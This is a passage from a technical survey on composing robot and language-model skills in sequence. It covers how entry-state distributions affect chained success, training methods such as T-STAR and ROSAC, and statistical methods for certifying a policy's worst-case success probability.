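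Learning one reset policy for every possible end state would take a lot of data. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) avoids this by training a small set of simple skills, such as picking up an object or closing a drawer, which a planner combines into a different reset sequence for each end state. The amount of training data then depends on the number of skills. The method assumes that these skills can undo anything the task leaves behind. Its goal is a condition on the scene, which many different states may satisfy. *SPIN* (2025) uses a more limited kind of reset, a learned connector that moves the robot to a state where the next skill is applicable. The skill may still fail from a state that passes the applicability check, so σ can vary among the states that pass.

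If a robot opens a drawer to put a bowl in it, the drawer has to stay open for the next skill. Wagh and colleagues therefore limit restoration to side effects that the next skill does not need and that the robot can reverse.

A similar problem arises in *UniCross* (2026), where a robot hand grasps an object, carries it to a target pose and then turns or shifts it within the hand. The last step succeeds less often in the sequence than when tested separately, because carrying the object leaves the hand facing downward or diagonally downward, while the separate tests draw its orientation at random. Returning the hand to a standard orientation would move the object away from its target pose, so the designer has to train and test the last step from the orientations in which carrying leaves the hand.

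## Can training raise success from the worst entry states?

Resets keep the robot away from entry states in which the next policy does badly. Training could instead improve the next policy in those states, or teach the previous policy to avoid ending in them. This is most useful when policies that do well alone fail when run in sequence, which happens in language models as well as in robots.

### Single operations and sequences of operations

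He and colleagues studied the problem in language models that update a data structure. A subtask is one operation, such as inserting a number into a list, and its entry state is the structure as the earlier operations left it. The experiments used arrays, binary search trees, Bloom filters, hash maps and heaps. Some models practised single operations, while others practised whole sequences and had to give the final state. A program checked each answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. Training problems had lengths from 5 to 10, and test problems went up to 30.

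Training the main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on single operations improved its performance on them but led to little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Training it on sequences improved its performance on both. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same asymmetry on mixed sequences.

The gap was widest for the segment tree, which a model builds by repeatedly splitting a list and merging summaries of the parts. Models trained on the separate steps performed them almost perfectly, but their accuracy on whole trees quickly fell to nearly zero as the lists grew. Training on whole trees helped considerably, although accuracy still dropped steeply with list length.

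Both groups trained for the same number of steps, but the second group practised more operations because each sequence contains several. This may explain part of the gap on mixed sequences. It doesn't explain the segment tree result well, because the first group had little left to learn about the separate operations.

In a pilot study, He and colleagues used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model translates a user's request into calls to Python functions. They trained one model on 300 requests that needed a single call and another on 300 that needed several. The asymmetry appeared again, but some of the multi-call requests need unrelated calls, such as looking up the weather in different cities, so the pilot is weaker evidence that changed entry states cause the failures.

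He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with Lemma 5.1, which uses the same change of weights as the coverage bound. Let q(c) be the probability of a situation c in single-operation training, and let μ_t(c) be its probability at step t of a sequence with no earlier mistakes. If ε is the average error rate on single operations, then

P(the sequence fails) ≤ C_T ε, where C_T is the largest value of Σ μ_t(c) / q(c).

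The sum runs over all T steps, so C_T is at least T even when training matches the sequences perfectly. The coverage factor C for a single subtask would be 1 in that case.

The bound is tight, meaning its two sides are equal in some cases. In the paper's example, a model must insert the numbers 1 to T into an empty list, in order, and it does every insertion correctly except the last. If training gives the T situations equal weight, the average error is 1/T, but every sequence fails. With 20 insertions, the model has an error rate of only 5 percent on single operations but never completes the task.

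The lemma assumes that a model is no more likely to make a mistake on an operation inside a long problem than on the same operation alone. It also requires single-operation training to include every situation that can arise. Segment trees don't meet this requirement, because a model building one may have to choose among several possible next steps.

### Robot skills after a handover

Robots that learn from demonstrations show a similar loss. *Long-VLA* (2025) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In the simulated benchmark CALVIN, the models did worse on the same task when continuing from earlier tasks than when starting from an independent state. *ManiUnit* (2026), a benchmark for long manipulation tasks, measures this sensitivity by testing each skill under three starting conditions that differ in the robot's configuration.

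One remedy is to train each skill from the states where the previous skill ends, as DIRL does. Wagh and colleagues tried this on their simulated kitchen chains, where 7.6 percent of runs completed all three skills. They added 581 demonstrations that began at handovers between skills, and the success rate rose to 11.4 percent. With about ten times as many demonstrations, the rate was 11.7 percent. Neither gain was statistically significant.

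These demonstrations came from runs in which a recovery system had already partly restored the scene. Without that system, the skills began in different states from those in the extra training. The same training raised success from 17.5 to 26.5 percent when the system was running. These results are consistent with extra training helping mainly when it starts from the states in which the skills begin during use, but Wagh and colleagues did not test whether training on the unrestored states would have worked.

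In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026) trained a simulated arm to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it, with a separate skill for each step. They trained each skill until it succeeded in at least 95 percent of episodes in three consecutive tests. They then ran the skill 500 times, saved the full simulator state at each success, and started the next skill's training from states drawn evenly from this pool. In sequence, the three skills succeeded at rates of 0.956, 0.912 and 0.985, for a product of about 0.86. Each rate was within 0.03 of the skill's rate when tested alone.

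The chain identity predicts this agreement when the start distribution D equals the arrival distribution ν, but the agreement concerns averages. A region that receives one arrival in a thousand would be missing from a pool of 500 states about 61 percent of the time, and the next skill would then get no practice there.

In the navigation half of the same work, an agent crosses a grid of four rooms with two skills, one for walking to a target and one for crossing a doorway. The training target for each skill was again 95 percent success. On ten new layouts, the combined agent reached its goal in 55.5 percent of runs. A route through two doorways takes five skill executions. At the target rate, all five would succeed about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵), so compounding explains only part of the loss. The walking skill had trained in a single room, and the new layouts had doors and targets that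 were unfamiliar to it.

### Rewarding final states that suit the next policy

*LodeStar* (2025) describes two kinds of remedy for failed handovers. A designer can train the next skill to cover the states where the previous one ends, or change the previous skill so that it ends where the next one can begin.

Policy sequencing, which Clegg and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes the first approach. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021) argues that this approach gets harder with every added subtask. A policy that handles more starting states tends to finish in more varied final states, and the next policy must handle all of them.

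Their own method, T-STAR, combines the two approaches. It still trains each policy on its predecessor's final states, but it also gives each policy a bonus reward for ending in states that suit the next policy. A separate neural network, called a discriminator, determines the bonus. It learns to output 1 for states from which the next policy has succeeded, and 0 for the previous policy's final states in general. Training alternates between the policies and the discriminators.

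A short calculation shows why this favours states with high σ. Suppose the next policy always starts from the previous policy's final states, which have distribution ν. A state s then appears among the successful starts in proportion to ν(s)σ(s), and the discriminator with the smallest squared error is

d(s) = σ(s) / (σ(s) + m),

where m is the mean of σ under ν. In the room with 100 equally likely entry states, m is 0.9505. The output is 0.51 for a state with σ = 0.99 and 0.17 for one in the corner, so the previous policy earns about three times the bonus for avoiding the corner. T-STAR also starts some episodes from the simulator's default states, however, so the discriminator can favour a state merely because it resembles those.

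Lee and colleagues compared T-STAR with policy sequencing on two pieces of simulated furniture, each with four assembly steps. Both methods started from the same kind of pretrained policies and received another 100 million training steps. T-STAR completed the table in 87 percent of runs and the chair in 56 percent, while policy sequencing completed the table in 59 percent and the chair in none. On the chair, policy sequencing learned the first three steps but never the fourth. The final states of its third policy spread out during training, while those of T-STAR's third policy became more concentrated.

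This supports the argument about growing entry sets, at least for these two tasks. T-STAR still needed 200 demonstrations for each part and 200 million training steps in total, and the arm returned to a fixed pose after each subtask. Part of the gain comes from moving ν towards states where σ is already high. The next policy may still fail in the states that the robot now avoids, and the robot would reach those states again if a designer replaced the previous policy.

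### A game against the choice of the next subtask

T-STAR trains for one fixed order of subtasks, and DIRL for one path. *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization* (Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) trains policies to work for subtasks in any order. Its main example is a small racing car that must drive any track made from five types of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. The car has one policy for each type. A policy that only tries to finish its own segment may leave the car close to a wall and facing it, so the next segment begins badly.

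They choose the policies to maximize

J = min over tasks of E[total discounted reward],

where a task is a sequence of segments. (The paper uses an infimum, because there are infinitely many sequences.) They then turn the problem into a game. One player drives the car. Whenever the car completes a segment, the other player, the adversary, looks at the car's state and chooses the next segment to make the driver's reward as low as possible.

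The driver's guaranteed reward in this game is never higher than J, because an adversary that sees the car's state can do at least as much harm as one that fixes the whole track in advance. For example, suppose a robot is equally likely to leave a room on the left or the right. It always reaches the next exit if that exit is on the same side, and reaches it half the time otherwise. If the task is fixed in advance, the robot's success rate is 0.75 for either exit. An adversary that sees which side the robot is on can lower this to 0.5 by choosing the opposite exit. A policy therefore does at least as well on every fixed task as it is guaranteed to do in the game.

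Value iteration solves the game when there are finitely many states. Let V(s, c) be the current estimate of the future reward from state s during subtask c. Each round has two steps:

1. For every exit state s, find the next subtask with the lowest estimated value. Call this value W(s) = min over c′ of V(s, c′), after converting s to the coordinates of the new segment.
2. For every state s in which subtask c is still running, set V(s, c) to the maximum over actions a of R_c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′, c).

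Here R_c is the reward for subtask c, and γ is the discount factor. U(s′, c) equals W(s′) if the action completes the subtask, and V(s′, c) otherwise. Each round multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ, so the estimates converge from any initial guess. With γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds reduce the error by a factor of 100.

The term W(s) makes a policy's reward depend on where it leaves the robot. In the earlier example of the shortcut along the wall, retraining made the first policy more reliable but lowered the true success rate of both subtasks together from 0.903 to 0.730. If the reward for each exit state is the next policy's success probability from there, instead of a fixed 1, training optimizes this joint success rate and rejects the shortcut.

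A second version of value iteration holds W fixed for a while. Each subtask then becomes a separate problem, in which finishing in state s gives a reward of W(s), and a designer can solve all of them in parallel before updating W. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that this version also converges.

For continuous states, two algorithms adapt soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that trains one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. ROSAC trains on sequences of subtasks. After each subtask, it usually picks whichever next subtask has the lowest estimated value, and sometimes picks one at random. It needs no separate network for the adversary. AROSAC trains the subtasks in parallel. It adds the exit states of every policy to a shared pool and starts new episodes from states drawn evenly from that pool.

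### Results on rooms and race tracks

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested both algorithms on tracks of up to 25 segments and on sequences of up to five identical rooms. Each room has L-shaped walls and three exits (left, right and straight ahead). They compared the algorithms with four others on random sequences and on sequences chosen by a search program to make the policies fail. ROSAC did best, AROSAC came second, and both clearly outperformed the rest.

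The most informative comparison is between AROSAC and an algorithm the paper calls DAGGER, which also trains each policy from a growing pool of exit states. The only difference is that DAGGER gives a policy no credit for leaving the robot in a good position. DAGGER could not complete long sequences. In the rooms, its robot sometimes left through the left half of an exit, which made the right exit of the next room hard to reach. Training from the states where earlier policies end was therefore not enough here, because some of those states were too difficult.

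The adversary's choices during training mattered less. A variant of ROSAC that always chose the next subtask at random, but still used the minimum in its value estimates, also learned good policies, though it needed more samples. With only three exits, random choice often produces difficult combinations. For example, a random sequence of five exits has a right exit directly after a left one about 41 percent of the time. With hundreds of subtasks, or a problem that appears only after one particular sequence, random choice would probably do much worse.

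### Worst-case tasks, average starting states

J takes the minimum over tasks, not over entry states. For each task, it averages over the initial state and all later randomness, including where the robot enters each room.

Suppose the robot can reach the room with 100 entry states by two routes. The first never leads to the corner, and the second leads there 30 percent of the time. The robot's success rate in the room is 0.99 by the first route and 0.753 by the second. The worst case over tasks is therefore 0.753, while σ_min is 0.20. If only one arrival in a thousand on every route were at the corner, the corner could lower the worst task's success rate by at most 0.001.

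As in ordinary training, this hardly matters in the finite-state version but matters with neural networks. AROSAC's pool does protect against changes in order. If each of five policies supplies a fifth of the pool, the arrivals after any one of them have a coverage factor of at most 5. The pool also contains exits from older versions of the policies, which can raise the factor.

### Choosing harder starting states

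An adversary can also choose the entry state itself. The training problem is then

maximize over policies the minimum over D of Σ D(s) σ(s).

The inner minimum is σ_min. In practice the adversary changes D gradually. After each batch of rollouts, it increases the weight of entry states with many failures, and the policy trains on the new mixture.

Such an adversary harms training if there is an entry state from which no policy can succeed. Suppose that in one of the 100 entry states the robot is already falling down a staircase. Then σ_min is 0 for every policy, so the objective no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones, and the adversary starts every episode from that state. A designer can remove the state from the entry set, but the previous subtask then needs a stricter exit set.

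Another solution is to reward the adversary for regret, the difference between the best achievable success and the policy's own. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2020, estimates regret by training a second policy on the same problems. The adversary gets no reward for problems that neither policy can solve. Jothimurugan and colleagues compared their algorithms with a version of PAIRED whose adversary chose subtasks, and PAIRED learned poor policies. They suggest that it failed because it does not exploit the division into subtasks, and because their own algorithms use SAC, which needs fewer samples. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well regret would work for choosing entry states.

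Prioritized sampling needs no adversary. The training program keeps an estimate of the failure probability φ(s) = 1 − σ(s) for each entry state and starts more episodes from states where this estimate is high. In the room with 100 entry states, sampling in proportion to φ would raise the corner's share of episodes from 5 to 81 percent.

This changes the objective in a simple way. If the estimates are accurate, the average policy-gradient step is proportional to

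Σ φ(s) ∇σ(s) = −½ ∇ Σ φ(s)²,

so the policy learns to reduce the sum of squared failure probabilities, not their plain sum. One state with a failure probability of 0.8 then counts as much as 64 states with a failure probability of 0.1. Higher powers of φ would bring the objective closer to the worst case. But if a state's estimate is mistakenly zero, the program never returns to it, so some episodes should still begin in states drawn evenly from the whole entry set.

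A third option is to maximize the average success over the worst fraction of starts, such as the worst 10 percent. This requires several rollouts from each sampled state, because a single failure may be due to chance. If σ is 0.99 everywhere, about 1 percent of single rollouts fail. The worst 5 percent of rollouts would include all of these failures, so the estimated success rate from the worst starts would be 0.80 instead of the true 0.99.

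### A higher minimum with a lower mean

A policy can score better on these objectives despite a lower average success probability. Suppose the policy network for the room with 100 entry states is too small to treat the corner separately, so the robot must use one speed everywhere. At high speed, it succeeds with probability 0.99 from 95 states and 0.20 from the five in the corner, where it tends to hit the wall. At low speed, it usually gets out of the corner but sometimes runs out of time, and it succeeds with probability 0.90 from every state.

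| Objective, with equally weighted starts | Fast policy | Slow policy | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 0.9505 | 0.90 | Fast |
| Mean success over the worst 50 percent of starts | 0.911 | 0.90 | Fast |
| Mean success over the worst 10 percent of starts | 0.595 | 0.90 | Slow |
| Mean squared failure probability (lower is better) | 0.032 | 0.010 | Slow |
| Worst-case success σ_min | 0.20 | 0.90 | Slow |

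Switching from the fast policy to the slow one raises the minimum success probability by 0.70 and lowers the mean by about 0.05. The slow policy is better in the running system if more than 11.4 percent of arrivals are in the corner. Across three such rooms, with 30 percent of arrivals in the corner, the fast policy succeeds 42.7 percent of the time and the slow one 72.9 percent. If the robot never arrives in a corner, the fast policy succeeds 97.0 percent of the time and the slow one still succeeds 72.9 percent.

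If the required success probability is 0.95, the slow policy falls short both in the worst case and on average, while the fast policy meets the requirement on average under equal weights. However, with the slow policy a designer can use a success probability of 0.90 for every route in the high-level model, compared with only 0.20 for the fast policy. A larger network might remove this conflict by learning to slow down only in the corner.

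### Training objectives and proven bounds

None of these methods provides a number that designers can safely use as σ_min. Choosing an objective doesn't guarantee how far training will improve it. The best achievable minimum may be too low, or training may produce a policy that is far from the best. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove convergence only in the limit and only for finite sets of states and actions. Their learning version requires infinitely many updates for every state-action pair, and the proofs do not cover the neural-network algorithms used for the car and the rooms.

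An adversary can also miss a weakness. ROSAC chooses difficult subtasks using its own value estimates. If those estimates are too high for a sharp left turn from a certain position, ROSAC will rarely choose that turn there and will collect little data to correct the error. Finding a bad starting state proves that σ_min is low, but σ_min may still be low if a search finds none.

The success rate during training doesn't reliably measure the final policy's mean or minimum success rate, because the policy keeps changing and the starting states are deliberately unrepresentative. When 81 percent of episodes begin in the corner, the fast policy's overall success rate is about 0.35, far below its mean of 0.9505 but above its minimum of 0.20. To estimate the mean or the minimum, a tester has to stop training and run new rollouts of the final policy from known entry states.

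## How can testing certify the worst entry state?

If an entry set is small enough to list, a tester can estimate σ separately at each state. A continuous entry set has too many states to list, so the tester also needs an assumption about σ.

### Testing every state

Suppose an entry set has 100 states and the required success probability is p = 0.95. The tester accepts a 5 percent chance of wrongly certifying a policy and divides it equally among the states, so each gets 0.05/100 = 0.0005. If σ(s) is below 0.95, the probability that n rollouts from s all succeed is less than 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 0.0005 at n = 149. The tester therefore needs 149 rollouts without a failure from each state, or 14,900 in all. By the union bound, the chance that any state with σ below 0.95 passes is then at most 5 percent.

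The policy that does poorly in the corners cannot pass, even though its pooled success rate was high enough. But the test also rejects good policies. A policy with σ = 0.99 at every state has only a 22 percent chance of completing 149 rollouts without a failure, so it would fail the test at about 78 of the 100 states. Allowing some failures and running more rollouts fixes this.

| Failures allowed per state | Rollouts per state | Total for 100 states | Chance that a state with σ = 0.99 passes |
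|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 14,900 | 22 percent |
| 1 | 196 | 19,600 | 42 percent |
| 2 | 236 | 23,600 | 58 percent |
| 17 | 700 | 70,000 | 99.97 percent |

With 700 rollouts per state, a policy with σ = 0.99 everywhere passes at all 100 states about 97 percent of the time.

These counts use the exact binomial distribution, which gives the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on a success probability. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound for pass-or-fail outcomes because it is valid for any number of rollouts, whereas the usual normal approximation can be too optimistic in small samples. Hoeffding's inequality is also valid but would need 2,376 rollouts per state to certify a success probability of at least 0.95 from an observed success rate of 0.99.

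The tester has to choose a row of the table in advance. Continuing to 196 rollouts after seeing one failure in 149 gives the state two chances to pass, which can nearly double the probability of certifying it wrongly.

A tester who only wants a verdict on the whole entry set does not need to divide the error among the states. If the policy is bad, at least one state has σ below 0.95, and the policy can pass only if that state passes. Testing each state with the full 5 percent error is therefore enough, which takes 59 rollouts without a failure per state, or 5,900 in all. Dividing the error is useful if a designer wants to drop the states that fail and certify the rest. Without the division, if there are 20 bad states, each with almost a 5 percent chance of passing, about one of them could remain in the reduced entry set.

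The number of rollouts needed per state depends more on the required probability p than on the number of states. When the allowed error is divided among the states, testing 1,000 states takes 194 rollouts each, compared with 149 each for 100 states, though the total grows about thirteenfold. Raising p to 0.99, roughly what Neary and colleagues needed for each subtask on their final route, takes 757 rollouts for each of 100 states.

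### Choosing the next state from the results so far

A fixed number of rollouts per state wastes effort on states whose status is already clear. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, study how quickly a tester can decide whether the lowest of several unknown averages is above or below a threshold, if each result may influence where the next sample comes from. Their answer depends on the divergence

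d(x, p) = x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)),

which measures how easily samples distinguish a success probability of x from one of p. For a 5 percent error, the expected number of rollouts is at least

- 2.65 / d(σ_min, p) if σ_min is below p;
- 2.65 × Σ 1/d(σ(s), p), summed over all entry states, if σ_min is above p.

For the policy with σ = 0.20 in the corners, the first bound is 1.4 rollouts. For a policy with σ = 0.99 at all 100 states, the second bound is about 10,700. A few rollouts from one state can be enough to reject a bad policy, but certifying a good one requires evidence from every state. States just above the threshold need many more rollouts than states well above it. A state with σ = 0.96 needs about 2,350, compared with 107 for one with σ = 0.99.

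The figure of 1.4 assumes that the tester already knows which states to test. Kaufmann and colleagues also prove that, if the permitted error is small enough, a test that treats all states alike must run rollouts from every state, even when the policy is bad.

A simple rule is to run the next rollout from the state with the smallest lower confidence bound. This is optimal in the long run for good policies, but for bad ones it runs too many rollouts from states other than the worst. Murphy Sampling works well in both cases. It keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of σ, draws one set of values in which at least one state is below the threshold, and runs the policy from the worst state in that draw. The test stops when one state is clearly below the threshold or all are clearly above it. The confidence bounds hold simultaneously for all rollouts, so the tester can check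 the results after each one without increasing the probability of error.

### Why a continuous entry set needs an assumption

In a continuous entry set, a policy can always have a bad region that the test misses. Suppose a test uses at most N rollouts and accepts a policy with σ = 0.99 everywhere. If the entry set is divided into M small regions, then on average at most N/M rollouts start in at least one of them. Suppose a second policy always fails from that region but has σ = 0.99 elsewhere. The results can differ only if a rollout starts in the region, which happens with probability at most N/M. When M is much larger than N, the test therefore accepts the second policy almost as often as the first. With a million rollouts and 100 million regions, the difference is at most one percentage point, and M can be arbitrarily large. The argument also covers tests whose starting states are chosen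 at random or in response to earlier results.

A limit on how fast σ can change rules out such narrow gaps. Suppose that

|σ(s) − σ(s′)| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

for all entry states. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz continuous with constant L. Suppose also that every entry state lies within a distance r of some tested point. The success probability at any state is then at most L·r below the value at its nearest tested point, so

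σ_min ≥ (lowest σ at a tested point) − L·r.

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this covering argument for conditions that must hold over a continuous set of states. In testing, σ is unknown even at the tested points, so a lower confidence bound replaces it.

The rolling ball's entry set fits in a four-dimensional box with sides of length 1. We take L to be 1 and measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. With r = 0.02, each tested point covers a box with sides of 0.04. Covering the larger box therefore takes 25 points per dimension, or 25⁴ = 390,625 in all.

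To certify 0.95, the tester must show that σ is at least 0.97 at every point. This takes 99 rollouts per point without a failure, or about 39 million in total. Only a simulator can run that many, so the certificate applies to the simulated ball.

Random starting points are less efficient because they leave gaps. It takes about 6.2 million draws to hit all 390,625 boxes with 95 percent confidence. A random point may also lie at the edge of its box, so r doubles to 0.04.

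The number of rollouts needed rises quickly as the margin g by which the true minimum exceeds p shrinks, because L·r and the sampling error must together fit within g. In k dimensions, the number of points grows like 1/gᵏ and the number of rollouts per point by up to 1/g², so the total can grow like 1/gᵏ⁺². In four dimensions, halving g can therefore require 64 times as many rollouts. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?*, found the same exponent in a related problem. They use rollouts from a grid of points to certify that a recurrent neural network's internal states remain distinguishable by their predictions, and they prove that no method can improve the exponent for that problem. Their proof does not cover certifying σ_min.

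### Where the constant L could come from

Randomness in the environment makes σ smoother, because two nearby starting states then lead to overlapping sets of next states. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* (2015) proves that if the density of the next state changes smoothly with the current state, so does the probability of staying in a safe set.

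In one dimension, suppose the next position has normally distributed noise with standard deviation w, and shifting the start by a small distance Δ shifts the mean next position by at most Δ. The probability of any later event then changes by at most Δ/(w√(2π)), so L is at most about 8 when w = 0.05. If L were 8 in the four-dimensional example, the test would need 8⁴ = 4,096 times as many points, or 1.6 billion.

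Less noise makes the bound worse. In a similar example, *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015) derives a constant of 1/(w²√(2πe)) for the density itself, so halving w quadruples the constant. General-purpose bounds can be looser still. The error bound in *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) multiplies such a constant by the time horizon, the grid size and the volume of the state space. All these results require a known noise distribution. The calculation must also include the policy, because a neural network that switches abruptly between actions can make the next state jump.

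Without randomness, σ is 0 or 1 at every state. If both values occur in a connected entry set, σ jumps between them and no finite L exists. Even a smooth reward doesn't guarantee a finite L. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) and *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) discuss deterministic policies in chaotic environments, where small differences between starting states grow exponentially. The theory then guarantees only that a policy's value changes by at most a constant times the distance raised to a power α that may be less than 1. If α were 0.5 for σ and the constant were 1, limiting the change to 0.02 would require r = 0.0004, and the four-dimensional box would need about 2.4 trillion points.

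Estimating L from the test results is circular. The steepest slope between tested points is only a lower bound on L, because σ may fall more steeply somewhere between them.

Other knowledge about the system can replace L. Samari and colleagues discuss monotone systems, in which trajectories that start in a certain order keep that order. If a designer can prove that σ never rises as the ball starts faster or farther from the exit, the worst state is at a corner of the box. A four-dimensional box has 16 corners, but the tester needs to check only one if the designer knows in which direction σ can fall along every coordinate.

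### Searching for the worst state

When σ is smooth, a tester can also stop sampling regions that look safe and concentrate on suspicious ones. *Verification and Parameter Synthesis for Stochastic Systems using Optimistic Optimization* (Musavi, Sun and colleagues, 2019) presents HooVer, a tool that searches for the initial state with the highest probability of reaching an unsafe condition. HooVer needs only a simulator that reports whether each run was unsafe, so it could also search for the entry state with the highest failure probability, 1 − σ(s).

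HooVer repeatedly divides the set of initial states in half, forming a tree of smaller and smaller regions. For each region it calculates an optimistic upper bound on the failure probability, which is the sum of

- the observed failure rate;
- an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the region gets more rollouts;
- an allowance for variation within the region, which shrinks as the regions get smaller.

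The search follows the higher bound down the tree, runs a batch of rollouts from a state in the region it reaches, and updates the bounds along the way. It favors regions where failures are frequent or where it has run few rollouts.

Musavi and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the worst failure probability and the failure probability at the returned state shrinks roughly as N^(−1/(d+2)), where N is the number of rollouts and d describes how quickly the number of nearly worst regions grows with tree depth. If only a few regions are nearly worst at each level, d is 0, and reducing the gap tenfold takes about 100 times as many rollouts, compared with about 10,000 times as many when d is 2.

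They tested HooVer on traffic scenarios with up to 18 vehicles and up to eight uncertain dimensions in the initial state. In a scenario with cars in a single lane, 800,000 simulated runs took about ten minutes. At that speed, the 39 million rollouts for the four-dimensional grid would take about eight hours. With batches of 100 runs, the worst initial state that HooVer found led to a collision with probability 0.976. With batches of 6,400, the search could examine far fewer states, and the worst one it found had a collision probability of 0.894. The second search therefore understated the worst-case collision probability by at least 0.08. HooVer usually did better than PlasmaLab, an established verification tool, when the simulation budget was large, especially if the dangerous region was small, but PlasmaLab did better with small budgets.

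The state HooVer returns gives only an upper bound on σ_min, so it cannot certify the lower bound that the high-level model needs. The theorem limits how far the search can fall short, but only on average over repeated searches and up to an unspecified constant. This limit also depends on smoothness parameters that are generally unknown. HooVer tries four settings and keeps the best result, which is a reasonable way to find bad states but does not rule out worse ones.

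### Guarantees for most of the start distribution

A tester who knows nothing about L can still bound how much of the start distribution D is bad. Suppose the tester could measure the success probability σ exactly at any state, and let v be the lowest value found in 299 draws from D. With 95 percent confidence, at most 1 percent of D has a success probability below v, because 299 draws will probably include a state from the worst 1 percent.

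This is a simple case of the scenario approach, which solves a design problem for a sample of cases and then bounds the share of all cases in which the solution fails. Samari and colleagues give a general rule for how many samples suffice:

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + number of design variables),

where ε is the permitted share of violations and β is the permitted probability that the guarantee is wrong. Very high confidence is cheap because β appears only in a logarithm. Halving ε doubles the number of samples, and reducing it to zero would take infinitely many.

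Conformal prediction gives a similar result by ranking states by value. If a tester draws 300 states, each is equally likely to have the lowest value (ignoring ties), so the last one drawn falls below the other 299 with probability 1/300. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) formally links the two methods. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares them with the holdout method, which tests a prediction on fresh samples. All three can bound the probability that a new draw from the same distribution violates the prediction. The paper's example predicts a region for the end state of a chaotic oscillator. The holdout bound on the violation probability was 2.3 percent with 1,500 fresh samples and 0.7 percent with 15,000.

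In a finite entry set, such a bound becomes a uniform guarantee once ε is smaller than the probability of every single state. But with 100 equally likely states, testing each one is more efficient than drawing 299 at random. In a continuous set, a single state usually has probability zero, so no positive ε is small enough. Adding a Lipschitz constant L helps, because if the share of bad states is too small to fill a ball of radius r, every state is within r of a good one. For the four-dimensional box with uniform draws, a bad share below 0.0001 gives r = 0.1, so the bound on σ_min is 0.1·L lower than the bound for most of D.

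In reality σ is unknown at every drawn state. Applying any of these methods to single rollouts would only bound the probability that the next rollout fails, which is the average-case guarantee again. Schnitzer and colleagues make this distinction for a policy that has to perform many tasks. They want to know how often a new task will be one that the policy handles reliably, so they draw n tasks and run several rollouts on each. For every task they calculate a lower bound on performance that is correct with probability at least 1 − β, then count the number k of bounds below the required level B. Their Theorem 5.1 states that, with confidence 1 − δ, the policy performs at level B or better on all but a share ε of the task distribution. The value of ε solves

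P(Bin(n − k, 1 − β) ≥ K) − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = P(Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − K),

where Bin(n, q) is the number of successes in n independent trials with probability q. K is the number of bounds that must be correct at the same time, so a few may be wrong. The tester can try every K from 0 to n − k and keep the smallest ε, and the factor n + 1 accounts for this choice.

Schnitzer and colleagues allow tasks to differ in their initial conditions, so "begin the subtask in state s" can count as a task, although they do not apply the theorem to entry states themselves. D then becomes the task distribution and σ(s) the performance. The following figures use this substitution and the settings of their grid-world experiment: 200 tasks, 1,000 rollouts per task, β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01.

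For a required success probability of 0.95, a state passes if no more than 25 of its 1,000 rollouts fail. If all 200 drawn states pass, ε is about 7 percent, so the tester has used 200,000 rollouts to show that σ is at least 0.95 on about 93 percent of D. In the room with 100 entry states, about ten of the draws would land in a corner. If exactly ten drawn states fail, the theorem certifies only 85 percent of D, although the true share is 95 percent.

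The sample size doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, which is the method's main advantage over a grid. Schnitzer and colleagues compared the certificates with results from ten million rollouts per environment. The certified shares never exceeded the measured ones and were often close to them, including for simulated walking robots. However, the robot may arrive mainly in the uncertified part of D, and the test gives no lower bound on σ there.

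### Finding failures

Adversarial search looks directly for states from which a policy fails. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) calls this falsification and distinguishes it from estimating how often a system fails.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, showed how much faster a guided search for failures can be than random testing. They studied a simulated humanoid that learned to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes from randomly drawn starting poses. Their method trains a neural network on records from earlier versions of the policy, which fell more often, to predict the probability of a fall given the starting pose. It then draws many poses and runs the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk. The median search found a fall after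 33 episodes. In a driving simulator, the method found a crash after about 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

Later work has applied similar ideas to robots. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a statistical model to choose the most informative real-world test conditions, and *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates simulated tests near the boundary between success and failure. The search can use an imperfect simulator because researchers can check what it finds. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports potentially unsafe behaviours that researchers found in generated video and then reproduced in the real world.

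One failed rollout may be bad luck, so the tester should run new rollouts from the suspicious state. If σ were at least 0.95 there, the probability of three or more failures in ten new rollouts would be at most 1.2 percent. The number of states searched beforehand doesn't affect this bound, because the new rollouts weren't used to choose the state.

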